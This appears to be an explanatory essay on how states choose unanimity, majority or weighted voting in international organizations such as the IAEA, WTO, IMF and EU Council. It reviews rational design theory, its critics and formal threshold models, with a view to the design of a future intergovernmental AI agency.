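# Why states choose unanimity, majority or weighted voting in international institutions, and what this predicts for an AI agency

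## Voting rules and the problems they are meant to solve

States create international organizations by treaty to deal with matters they cannot handle well alone, such as trade, lending, nuclear inspection and security. Each organization has rules that fix how much support a proposal needs to become a decision. In some organizations a single state can block a decision that all the others want, while in others that state can be outvoted and the decision goes ahead. Why would a government accept a rule under which it can be outvoted, or one that lets a single other state block what the rest want?

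The same governments often belong to some institutions that decide by majority and others where a single member can block a decision. On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In the Security Council, however, each of them can veto any sanctions, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) called punitive measures unlikely for that reason. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), any member can block a decision. In March 2026 the 129 members that had joined an agreement on investment asked to add it to the WTO's treaties, and India's opposition alone kept it out, according to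 IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

The founders of an AI agency, meaning an intergovernmental body with some power to set, verify or enforce rules on advanced AI, would also have to choose between unanimity, majority and weighted voting. The states whose companies build the most capable systems, currently mainly the United States and China, might refuse to join an agency that could overrule them. But if each of them could block its decisions, the agency might never rule against either.

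### The rules

Under strict unanimity, a decision needs the yes vote of every member. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU law, uses a slightly softer version for foreign policy, enlargement, the long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. The Council's *How does the Council vote?* explains that an abstention does not block a decision, so a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain.

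Under consensus, a decision passes without a vote if no member present formally objects, so a member that stays silent or stays away cannot block it. The WTO works this way. Its founding treaty also provides for a vote when consensus fails, as Naidu (2026) explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, but members hardly ever hold one. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, gives the admission of Ecuador in the 1990s as one of the rare votes, and concludes that each of the 166 members in effect holds a veto.

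An objection has less force in organizations that vote when talks fail. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora 1980) notes that a lone dissenter in such an organization can force a vote, but the dissenter can then lose it. This is roughly what happened in Vienna, where Iran's mission complained that the board had acted without consensus.

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. The IAEA board decides most questions by simple majority. A qualified majority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds. The EU Council uses a qualified majority for about 80 percent of its legislative work. At least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27) must vote yes, and those states must together hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

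Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes depend mostly on a quota that reflects the size of a member's economy.

A veto is the power of one member, or a small group, to block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council has one, but the ten elected members do not. Weighted voting can also create a veto that the treaty does not name. The IMF needs 85 percent of the votes to amend its articles or change its quotas, and only the United States has enough votes to block this alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note.

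### Votes, thresholds and binding force

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find the variety of these rules bewildering and all of the main systems unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing a rule that lets the group act while protecting each member's legitimate interests. The variety is somewhat less confusing if one separates how an organization allocates votes, what share of them a decision needs, and whether the decision binds members that voted against it.

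The IMF shows why the distribution of votes and the threshold need separate treatment. An amendment needs 85 percent of the votes, but which minorities this protects depends on how votes are distributed. If the Fund's roughly 190 members had one vote each, it would take 29 of them to block an amendment. Under the Fund's weighted voting, the United States can block one alone, and no other member can.

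A voting rule must also specify whose votes count towards the total. In the IAEA vote on Iran, 23 members voted yes, three voted no, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it was behind on its payments. The yes votes made up 88 percent of all yes and no votes, but just under 66 percent of the 35 seats, one vote short of two thirds.

Whether a decision binds members is separate from how they vote on it. The UN General Assembly gives every state an equal vote, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can adopt decisions that all UN members must carry out, which helps explain why its permanent members guard their vetoes. The WTO's amendment rules fall in between. Most amendments that alter members' rights and obligations take effect once two thirds of the members accept them, but only for those that have accepted. A member that has not accepted can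 keep to the old text unless a three-fourths majority decides that it must accept the amendment, leave, or get the other members' consent to stay.

States may not comply even with legally binding decisions. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, starts from the fact that no outside authority can force a sovereign state to follow a vote it lost. A voting rule therefore works only if the losers have their own reasons to comply. Van den Bossche similarly argues that WTO members are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests.

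States also bargain hard over voting rules because the rules are difficult to change later. The WTO's consensus rule is an extreme case. Two thirds of the members can submit a change to this rule for acceptance, but the change takes effect only if every member accepts it, so any member can keep its veto by refusing.

### From unanimity to majorities and weights

Early international organizations mostly used unanimity, on the view that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. Zamora records that as late as 1919, during the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant, Britain's Lord Robert Cecil insisted that decisions between states could only ever be unanimous. But the commission that managed navigation on the Rhine had already used weighted votes early in the nineteenth century to choose its chief inspector, and technical unions later turned to majority voting because unanimity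 was impractical and their powers were narrow, according to Forethought. After the First World War, some commodity organizations weighted votes by exports and imports. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 gave the IMF and the World Bank weighted voting. The UN Charter of 1945 departed from unanimity more fully than any earlier treaty, according to the American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946), though the five permanent members of the Security Council kept their vetoes. In the European Community, unanimity was the most common procedure after 1958, but each later treaty reform widened the use of qualified majorities, according to the research centre CVCE. Destatis' *New method of calculating a qualified majority in the Council* describes how the present double majority replaced, in November 2014, a system of weighted votes that dated from 1957. The WTO, founded in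 1995, is an exception to this trend, because its treaty formally adopted the consensus practice of its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

### The problems behind the rules

Rational design is the theory that states deliberately choose an institution's features to solve the cooperation problem they face. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal set it out in 2001 in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They use "control" to mean who decides within an institution, and they measure it mainly by voting rules. They assume that states pursue their own goals, care enough about the future for cooperation to be possible, find institutions costly to build and run, and dislike risk. They accept that institutions also evolve, imitate one another and sometimes fail because their founders misjudged the situation. But they claim that differences in design are not random,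 and that a few features of the cooperation problem explain many of them.

A distribution problem arises when states disagree over which of several workable agreements to adopt, because each agreement favours different states. When Canada and the United States divide the West Coast salmon catch, both know how many fish there are, but they argue over who gets how many. An enforcement problem arises when states are tempted to break an agreement that benefits everyone if all keep it. Most issues involve some of each. If a surprise attack could paralyse an opponent, fear of cheating on an arms treaty would far outweigh any dispute over the exact number of weapons. The later rounds of GATT trade talks mostly posed a distribution problem, because the parties were fighting over who would make which concessions.

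The number of actors is the number of states whose actions affect one another on the issue, whether or not they become members. Koremenos and colleagues include power asymmetry under this heading, meaning that some states matter more than others to an institution's success because of their money, capability or ability to do harm. For instance, many countries produce some oil or copper, but a few dominate world output.

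The theory also separates three kinds of uncertainty:

- Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what other states are doing. A government that has given up biological weapons research may be unable to tell whether its neighbours have done so too.
- Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what other states want. India's nuclear tests could have reflected ambition against Pakistan or fear of China.
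- Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing what consequences an agreement or an action will have. Several governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and none of them knew how much oil lay there.

Koremenos and colleagues distinguish hidden behaviour from ignorance about consequences because hidden behaviour often makes cooperation harder, whereas ignorance about consequences can sometimes make it easier.

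### Two testing standards

Suppose states A and B trade a product, and each has its own standard for testing the product's safety. If both use the same standard, the state that set it gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 1. If they use different standards, the product cannot cross the border and both get 0.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | both get 0 |
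| **A uses B's standard** | both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |

This is a distribution problem because both states want to use the same standard, but each prefers its own. Once they agree, neither is tempted to cheat. If they settle on A's standard, B gets 1 by using it and 0 by going back to its own, so B keeps to the agreement without inspectors or penalties. Koremenos and colleagues use technical standards as their example of an issue with no enforcement problem.

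Both states do worse when they fail to agree. If each chooses separately and insists on its own standard three times out of four, neither can do better by insisting more or less often. Their choices then match only three times in eight, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75. B would get more than that if both used A's standard.

With two voters, majority and unanimity are the same rule, because more than half of two is two. The rules differ once there is a third state. Suppose C has the same interests as A. Under majority rule, A and C can adopt A's standard over B's objection, and B will still follow it, since its payoff is 1 if it matches them and 0 if it doesn't. Under unanimity, B can hold out for its own standard, but A and C can also hold out for theirs.

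In a variation on the earlier example, two states have settled on A's standard, but the tests are expensive, and a state can announce the standard and then quietly skip them. A state that skips them gains 2, and the other loses 3 because unsafe goods reach its market.

| | B runs the tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the tests** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 2, B gets 0 |

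Each state gains 2 by skipping, whatever the other does. If both skip, however, they get 2 and 0 instead of 3 and 1, so each is worse off by 1. A vote does not solve this enforcement problem, because B can vote for the standard and then ignore it.

Repetition may help. Suppose each state runs the tests for as long as the other does, and stops for good after the first breach. A state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 1 in every later round. Each state therefore does better by continuing to test if it values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by this minimum value. If skipping saved 2.5 instead of 2, the minimum would rise to five sixths. The calculation assumes that each state can see whether the other runs its tests. If they cannot, the states also face uncertainty about behaviour, and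 the threat to stop testing is a much weaker deterrent.

In another variation on the first table, the states no longer know which of them a given standard will favour, perhaps because the product is new. Each standard is equally likely to give A the 3 and B the 1, or the reverse. Both standards are then worth 2 on average to each state, so neither has a reason to prefer one over the other, and uncertainty about the state of the world has removed the distribution problem.

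A different gap in knowledge has the opposite effect. Suppose the states know who gains from each standard, but any shared standard has a one-in-four chance of missing a dangerous fault, which would cost each state 8. This risk lowers every expected payoff from matching by 2. A's standard is now worth 1 to A and −1 to B, and B's standard is worth −1 to A and 1 to B. Under either standard, one state would now prefer no agreement, which gives it a new reason to want a veto.

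Uncertainty about preferences would make the talks harder even without the fault. B has reason to say that A's standard is worthless to it, whether or not that is true, because A might then give way. A may be unable to tell whether B is being truthful.

Unequal power changes what a vote can achieve. If there were ten states instead of two and B made nearly all of the product, the other nine could adopt A's standard by nine votes to one, but most of the goods would go untested unless B decided to follow it.

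## The rational design predictions about control

Rational design theory predicts how an institution's rules would change if one feature of the problem changed and everything else stayed the same. Koremenos and colleagues make sixteen such predictions, three of them about control, in the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. They call the predictions conjectures because they adapted them from several existing models rather than deriving them from one. They accept that the conjectures need not be consistent with one another, which matters for voting rules because having many participants and having high uncertainty push states towards opposite rules.

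### What the theory assumes about states

The theory assumes that states design institutions purposefully, but the result is a compromise and may not be what any one government wanted. Koremenos and colleagues study that compromise without modelling the bargaining behind it. A state can lose individual votes and remain a member, but it will leave if it does not gain from membership over the long run.

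Another assumption is a long shadow of the future, meaning that states value later gains enough to give something up now, for instance by obeying a vote they lost. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Koremenos and colleagues add that a long shadow has a drawback, because states bargain harder over terms that will affect them for longer, as voting rules usually do.

Transaction costs are the costs of reaching and running an agreement, as opposed to the costs of doing what it requires. If two states build a dam together, the negotiations are a transaction cost but the concrete is not. Transaction costs rise with the number of states involved.

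Finally, the theory assumes that states are risk-averse, and most of the case for vetoes depends on this assumption. A risk-averse state prefers a sure gain of 1 to a coin toss between gaining 10 and losing 8, even though the coin toss is also worth 1 on average.

### Numbers, contributions and uncertainty

The first conjecture on control, V1, is that individual control decreases as the number of members increases. This is partly arithmetic, because one vote in thirty counts for less than one vote in ten, but larger groups are also expected to choose rules under which no single state can block a decision. In a large group, any state with a veto can stop a decision, or threaten to do so until the others make a concession. Each state therefore gives up its own veto to remove everyone else's. It will sometimes be outvoted, but it can still leave, which limits how much harm a majority can do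 to it. Koremenos and colleagues give the EU as their example, because its members moved towards qualified majority voting as their number grew.

They support V1 with results from the theory of voting. The political theorist Brian Barry, for instance, showed that majority voting gives members the highest expected benefit when issues recur and the members are in similar positions. The second condition is hard to meet, and a state that expects to be in the minority on most issues gains little from a rule that is best on average.

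States may also choose the number of members together with the voting rule, a possibility Koremenos and colleagues allow for in a note. Founders might weigh a small club with vetoes against a large organization with majority voting. In that case the size of the group does not explain the rule, since the founders chose both at once.

V2 is the conjecture that control becomes more unequal as members' contributions do. A contribution can be money, but it can also be behaviour that the institution cannot succeed without. Suppose a joint naval patrol is worth 12 in total and needs A's ships and a port in either B or C. The three states could join in six orders. A's arrival makes the patrol possible in four of them, B's in one and C's in one. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, divides the 12 in the same proportions, so A gets 8 and the others get 2 each. B and C accept this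 because they have no patrol without A. By the same reasoning, the other founders of the UN gave the permanent members of the Security Council their vetoes because they considered those states' military and financial support essential to enforcing its resolutions.

V2 does not specify whether the larger contributor will get more votes, a veto or a reserved seat. It also treats contributions as given, although states may set them with control in mind. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), the article that concludes the special issue, describes how this happened at Bretton Woods. The US government used its bargaining power to cap the largest contribution to the IMF at the amount Congress would authorise. Since votes depended on contributions, this ensured that no other state would have more control than the United States.

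The conjecture also applies better when states first write the rules than in later decades. Japan and Germany have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the Security Council. In an old institution, rising powers usually have less say than they would get in a new one, and declining powers have more.

V3 is the conjecture that states keep more power to block decisions when they are uncertain about the state of the world. A risk-averse government that cannot foresee what an institution will decide wants protection against the worst decisions. A veto protects a single state, and a high voting threshold protects any group large enough to block a proposal.

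Koremenos and colleagues compare this to the US Congress, where legislators often put a project in every member's district. If 100 legislators have money for 100 projects, a bare majority of 51 could split the projects and get nearly two each, but nobody knows in advance who will be in that majority. Every legislator expects one project on average either way, so those who dislike risk prefer to guarantee one for each district.

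Vetoes are one possible response to uncertainty about the state of the world. States can also pay a central body to gather and share information, which reduces the uncertainty without changing the voting rule.

### The conjecture the authors dropped

Koremenos and colleagues originally had a fourth conjecture on control, that states keep more power to block as the distribution problem becomes more severe. They dropped it because they judged it logically equivalent to V3. If a state knows that an agreement will favour others, it can ask for compensation or better terms before it joins. It needs a veto only against losses it cannot yet identify. On this view, the distribution problem leads to vetoes only because states are uncertain how future gains and losses will fall. The case studies had strongly supported the dropped conjecture, so removing it did not make the theory's record look better.

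The argument for equivalence is persuasive when states can settle the whole bargain in advance, but less so when they cannot. In the testing standards example, A and C can outvote B. If the group chooses a new standard every year, B knows it will lose every time. A and C could promise to compensate B, but they could later vote to stop paying. B then has good reason to want a veto, even though it faces no uncertainty about the state of the world. The dropped conjecture therefore seems to add something to V3 for states that expect to be in a permanent minority.

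### When numbers and uncertainty conflict

Many international problems involve both a large number of states and great uncertainty. In these cases, V1 predicts that states will give up their vetoes, while V3 predicts that they will keep them. A constructed example shows what the outcome depends on.

Suppose a group of states founds an organization without knowing what proposals will come before it. Each proposal is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a given state, and the state will find out which before it votes. If every proposal passes, the state can expect an average gain of 1 per proposal.

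If every member has a veto, the state blocks all the proposals on which it would lose 8, but it gains 10 from a good proposal only if nobody else blocks it. Suppose each other member has a 10 percent chance of blocking it, independently of the rest. In a body of 10, a good proposal gets past the nine other members with a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. Half of all proposals are good for the state, so it expects to gain about 1.9 per proposal, compared with 1 if everything passes. In a body of 30, a good proposal passes only about 5 percent of the time, and the state expects to gain about 0.2. With these numbers, the state prefers vetoes for all in a body of up to 16 members and prefers to let everything pass in a larger one.

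The next table adds different degrees of uncertainty by widening the gap between good and bad outcomes while keeping the average at +1. A state that lets everything pass therefore expects +1 in every column. Each entry is what a state expects if every member has a veto.

| Members | +3 or −1 | +10 or −8 | +20 or −18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.94 | 3.87 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
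| 30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Vetoes are better wherever the entry is above 1. They become less attractive as the group grows, as V1 predicts, and more attractive as the range of outcomes widens, as V3 predicts. With 20 members, the state gives up the veto when the outcomes are +10 and −8 but keeps it when they are +20 and −18.

The calculation so far assumes that the state cares only about averages, but the theory assumes that states dislike risk. A little risk aversion changes the result. If the state counts losses 20 percent more heavily than gains, letting everything pass is worth only 0.2 in the middle column, slightly less than the 0.24 it expects from vetoes in a body of 30. The theory does not specify how risk-averse states are, so it cannot predict which of the two conjectures will prevail in a large and uncertain field.

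The number of separate interests also matters more than the number of members. If the 30 members formed three blocs of ten, and the states in each bloc wanted the same things, a good proposal would need the consent of only two other blocs. The state would then expect about +4 per proposal under vetoes, compared with +1 if everything passes.

The example also depends on when the state learns what a proposal is worth. If it still doesn't know when it votes, its veto is of little use because it can't tell which proposals to block, but the other members' vetoes still deprive it of good proposals. V3 therefore fits best where states are uncertain when they create an institution but well informed by the time they vote. Where the consequences appear only years after a decision, states need a way to get out of the decision or revise it.

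### Substitutes for a veto

An escape clause allows a state to suspend an obligation in difficult circumstances while the agreement continues for everyone else. Koremenos and colleagues describe it as a veto that applies only to the state using it. In the example above, suppose a member could excuse itself from any decision that would harm it, and that the benefit of a decision shrinks in proportion to the members who opt out. A good proposal would be worth 9 instead of 10 on average, and a bad one would cause no loss. The state would expect to gain 4.5 per proposal, regardless of the number of members.

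An escape clause performs this well only if the harm comes from the state's own obligations and the decision still works when some members opt out. It would not protect a state from pollution that a vote allowed its neighbour to emit. A ban on a dangerous weapon may lose most of its value if even one capable state opts out. States also have an incentive to interpret escape clauses more broadly than the drafters intended, so the clauses usually need to make states give something up or face some outside check when they use them.

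Withdrawal is more drastic. Suppose the state in the example belongs to a body without vetoes, has just lost a vote that will leave it 8 worse off, and can avoid that loss by leaving. Leaving would also mean giving up an average gain of 1 on each later proposal, so the state does better to stay if it expects more than eight further proposals. The right to leave therefore protects a state well only if it could do nearly as well outside.

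Renegotiation lets states correct a bargain once they have seen how it works. Commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years and then expire unless the parties renew them. For the Antarctic Treaty's first thirty years, the parties could change it only by unanimous consent. After that, when they knew far more about its costs and benefits, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule. V3 predicts this sequence, with a veto while uncertainty is high and majority rule once it has fallen.

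Like vetoes, renegotiation becomes more burdensome as the number of members grows. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements among some forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven large economies of the G7. A large organization may therefore struggle to replace vetoes with frequent renegotiation.

States can also accept majority voting but limit what the majority may decide. This moves them from the right-hand column of the table towards the left, where vetoes serve no purpose even in a body of five. The European Payments Union, which settled trade balances in Western Europe after the Second World War, had a board that voted by majority, but it limited the board's powers and let each government veto the board's decisions in a higher body.

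The theory does not predict which of these devices states will choose, and Koremenos and colleagues admit in their concluding article that they offer no argument about when one would replace another. This makes V3 difficult to test. If states facing great uncertainty adopt majority voting with a generous escape clause, they have protected themselves as the theory expects, but a researcher who recorded only the voting rule would count the case against it. If any protective device counts as support, however, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict the conjecture.

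### Risk, uncertainty and norms

The editors of the special issue invited the political scientist Alexander Wendt to comment on it from outside their approach. One of his objections, in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), is that the theory treats uncertainty as risk. Under risk, an actor can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as in the example of +10 and −8. Under true uncertainty, the actor does not know the probabilities and may not even know what could happen.

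Koremenos and colleagues concede the criticism but reply that they used the tools that existing theory offered, and that it would be worse to leave solvable problems alone because others remain unsolved. They add that states rarely build extensive institutions before they understand the problem. In the first years of the climate negotiations, for instance, states worked largely on reaching a shared understanding of the problem.

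This reply may be right for institutions that states create slowly, after the science has settled. It is less useful when governments want rules before they understand the consequences. The direction V3 predicts is probably still right in that case, since a government that cannot list the dangers has more reason to want a way to stop a decision. But nobody could fill in the table above, so the trade-off between numbers and uncertainty would be a matter of judgement. Governments might also create only a weak institution, or none.

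Katzenstein (2025), in *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, makes the same objection to most scholarship on world politics, arguing that scholars habitually treat uncertainty as calculable risk and are then surprised by major events. One example is the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, who bet around 1980 that the Soviet Union would last another century. Another is the effects of technologies that nobody has invented yet, where neither the events nor their probabilities are known. An AI agency would face much the same difficulty, because it would make rules for systems that did not exist when its founders chose how to vote. However, scholars' failed forecasts are only indirect evidence about treaty design. Governments that cannot calculate the odds must still agree on a voting rule, and a theory of how they do so can be useful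 even if it is imprecise.

Wendt's other main objection is that states may follow norms, doing what they consider fitting for a state of their kind instead of weighing consequences. He calls this a logic of appropriateness. He expected states to prefer rigid rules in fields such as human rights, and pointed out that human rights law contains no exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues answered with data from a random sample of 149 international agreements. Escape clauses appeared in 24 percent of the human rights agreements but in only 5.4 percent of the economic ones.

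The figures count against Wendt's prediction about rigid rules, but they are weak evidence about voting. The most important norm for voting is the equality of sovereign states, which supports giving each state one vote and requiring its consent. Lord Robert Cecil's insistence on unanimity in 1919 may have reflected this norm, British interests, or both. Cases where norms and interests favour different rules are more informative, such as when a state that pays most of the costs accepts one vote like every other state.

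Wendt also argued that explaining past institutions is different from designing future ones, because designers need to know which institutions work and what goals they should serve. Koremenos and colleagues agree that effectiveness needs more study. Their theory can help predict which voting rule states would accept, but a rule that every government accepts may still prevent the institution from acting.

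### Omissions, power and bargaining

*The Limits of "Rational Design"* (Duffield 2003) criticises the theory from within the same rationalist tradition. The theory has no explicit account of states' interests, power or ideas, or of existing institutions. In Duffield's view, distribution and enforcement problems result from what states want, can do and believe, so they are not basic causes.

The omission of existing institutions matters for voting rules because states that can save time and money by using an organization they already have will often adopt its voting rule, whether or not it suits the new problem. For instance, the countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO because the WTO offered better enforcement. This put intellectual property under the WTO's consensus rule, which the members had adopted for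 trade.

Duffield also counted 35 possible links between the theory's causes and the five design features it is meant to explain, and found conjectures for only 16. The conjectures link control to the number of actors, the asymmetry among them and uncertainty about the state of the world, but not to the enforcement problem or uncertainty about behaviour. The theory therefore does not predict how the temptation to cheat, or the difficulty of detecting cheating, affects the choice of voting rule. Duffield acknowledges that not every cause has to affect every feature, but this is a large gap for an organization meant to verify compliance.

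The evidence on control was thin as well. By Duffield's count, only 4 of the 37 tests in the special issue concerned control. Two supported V3, one gave V2 qualified support, and the single test of V1 went against it. Koremenos and colleagues themselves call these findings sparse. Duffield adds that the framework offers no way to measure uncertainty, and that some uncertainty can nearly always be found in international relations. This is a serious problem for V3, because a researcher who starts from an institution with vetoes and looks for uncertainty will probably find it. A proper test must compare cases with more and less uncertainty.

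The reply, *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), defended the decision to study only explicit and observable arrangements. It also argued that a shared theory and set of conjectures made the case studies more informative together than they would have been alone. This answers the complaint that the project was too narrow, but shared conjectures help only if researchers also measure the same things in the same way, and Duffield found that they often had not.

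Realists, who see international institutions mainly as instruments of powerful states, object that the theory neglects power. Koremenos and colleagues respond that V2 already roughly matches realist expectations and that researchers can add power to the framework as another cause. They also argue that omitting power distorts the other results only if power is correlated with the causes they include, and they doubt that it is. For example, uncertainty about the state of the world usually comes from nature or technology and affects strong and weak states alike.

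Duffield disagrees, because power affects how severe the other problems are. In the earlier example of skipped safety tests, a strong state may be able to absorb a loss from its partner's cheating that a weak state could not. The claim about uncertainty also may not hold when only a few states develop a technology. Those states may understand its effects better than the rest, in which case the more powerful states are also the better informed ones.

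The neglect of bargaining is a particular problem for V2. Koremenos and colleagues describe unequal control as an exchange, in which smaller members grant extra votes or a veto because they want the larger one to take part. But a powerful state could impose the same voting rule by threatening to make the others worse off if they refuse, and Duffield points out that the framework leaves out imposed arrangements. Under either account, strong states would have more control, so the voting rule alone cannot show which is correct. One would also have to know what the weaker states could have obtained without the agreement.

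*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) keeps the theory but tests hypotheses about treaty design on new evidence, a random sample of agreements in economics, the environment, human rights and security. It examines detailed provisions on duration, monitoring, punishment, escape and withdrawal, and restates V2 directly in terms of power. The random sampling addresses part of Duffield's complaint about how the earlier project chose its cases. Koremenos also argues that states would neglect such details if international law did not matter to them, which is a reasonable answer to the realist view that institutions merely reflect power. However, this does not settle the question of bargaining, because states also have reason to fight over details when each is trying to gain at the others' expense.

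## Models of how large a majority states should require

Rational design theory predicts when states will keep or give up vetoes, but not whether an organization will require 51, 67 or 85 percent of the votes. Economists and political scientists have formally modeled that choice since the 1960s. Most of their models assume that the losers of a vote have to accept the result, which is reasonable for citizens and legislators but not for sovereign states. Dropping the assumption changes which rule is best.

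### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Its sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, considers a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. That person expects two kinds of cost.

External costs are the losses a member suffers when others make decisions against its interest. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group, fall as the required number of votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because each member can then block any decision that would harm it.

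Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of members who must agree, and rise steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs only some members' votes, its supporters can turn to another member if one asks too much. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of bargains that never happen as a decision cost, and they suggest that under unanimity the total could approach infinity in a large group.

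The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. The next table uses invented numbers for an organization of ten states.

| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The best rule here requires eight votes. If bad decisions did a tenth of the damage, the best rule would require six votes, and if they did fifteen times the damage, it would require unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use several rules, with the strictest for decisions that could take away rights its members already hold. Rational design's V3 concerns the first of these costs, and its V1 mostly concerns the second.

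The voting rule also affects whether states want an organization at all. Suppose each of the ten states would lose 14 if governments kept dealing with the problem separately. They would join only if decisions required eight or nine votes. With a lower threshold they would be too exposed to bad decisions, and with unanimity they would lose more from haggling than from the problem itself. A government that rejects a proposed organization may therefore agree with its purpose and object only to its voting rule.

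If a majority can pass only measures that apply to every member alike, being outvoted harms a member less, so members can accept a lower threshold.

The two curves explain why thresholds differ, but predicting a particular threshold requires measuring the costs. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, doubted that the two kinds of cost could even be added on a single scale. An observer who is free to draw the curves after seeing which rule states chose can make almost any rule appear to minimize total cost.

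The argument also requires members who cannot tell which side they will usually be on. Buchanan and Tullock write that members must enter the negotiation as "equals", with no differences that would predict lasting coalitions. They admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which has a clear advantage from the start. Many international organizations resemble that society. Members of a lending institution, for example, generally know whether they will be lenders or borrowers.

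### Why simple majority can be best

Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about the halfway point and saw little reason to prefer a threshold of 51 percent to one of 49. Rae reached a different conclusion by asking a narrower question. He asked which threshold makes a committee member least likely to be disappointed, either because the committee rejects a proposal the member supports or because it adopts one the member opposes.

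Suppose each member of a five-member committee is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it. If a proposal needs three votes to pass, a member gets its way about 69 percent of the time. The figure falls to about 63 percent if four votes are needed, and to 53 percent under unanimity. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that minimizes a member's chance of not getting its way, whatever the size of the committee.

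Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, prove that no voting rule satisfies more members on average than majority rule. On any single vote, majority rule picks the outcome the larger side wants, which is the outcome that satisfies the most members. With an even number of members, ties make one neighbouring rule equally good.

This seems to contradict Buchanan and Tullock, who argue in their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. Rae also leaves out the time and effort of reaching decisions, yet finds that simple majority is best. The results differ because Rae's committee can only accept or reject a proposal. If a proposal helps four members and harms the fifth, unanimity blocks it even though most members want it. If bargaining took no time or effort, the four could compensate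 the fifth until all five agreed, and unanimity would not block any worthwhile proposal. The case for overruling a minority therefore depends on obstacles to compensation, such as haggling, bluffing or a loss that no payment could make good.

The Rae-Taylor result depends most heavily on the assumption of equal stakes. Suppose each supporter of a proposal would gain g and each opponent would lose h. If a share s of the members support it, the group benefits overall when s × g is greater than (1 − s) × h, so s must exceed h/(g + h). The best threshold is therefore one half if gains and losses are equal, two thirds if an unwanted change hurts twice as much as a wanted one helps, and 90 percent if it hurts nine times as much. Rae calls such unequal weights positional preferences and associates them with conservatives, who mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. States that regard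 any new obligation as a loss of sovereignty could prefer a high threshold for the same reason.

Stakes can also differ between members. If two states would each gain 1 from a decision and a third would lose 3, approving it by majority vote leaves the group worse off by 1. Such cases matter little if strong feelings are equally common on both sides. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that simple majority can do worse than other rules when small minorities tend to care more than the majorities that outvote them. Every member may then do better under a rule that decides by coin toss unless one side has a large majority. States are unlikely to adopt such a rule, but the result suggests that majority voting does most harm when small minorities have more at stake than the majority.

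Taylor's proof also assumed that members decide independently. Schmitz and Tröger point out that the result doesn't need this assumption if stakes are equal, because siding with the larger group satisfies more members even when they think alike. Members also don't have to be equally likely to support change. Simple majority still produces the most total satisfaction, but it may no longer be best for each member.

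Each state must consent to join, so a voting rule that gives the largest total gain may still be rejected. *United We Vote* (Eguia 2006) models a group deciding whether to cast all its votes together in a larger body, as the EU's members might do in the UN General Assembly. Deciding the common position by simple majority gives the group its largest total gain, but a member whose views differ from the rest may lose and refuse to join. A higher threshold benefits every member in more cases, and letting one member opt out sometimes does so where no threshold can. Founders may therefore choose a threshold above the one that is best on average, because it is the lowest that every state will accept.

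### When nobody can make the losers obey

Maggi and Morelli drop the assumption that outvoted states must comply. Their article, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, circulated in 2003 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2006. In its model, governments face an endless series of decisions on whether to take a joint action, such as raising a common tariff or adopting a common standard. The action benefits every member equally, but only if all of them carry it out.
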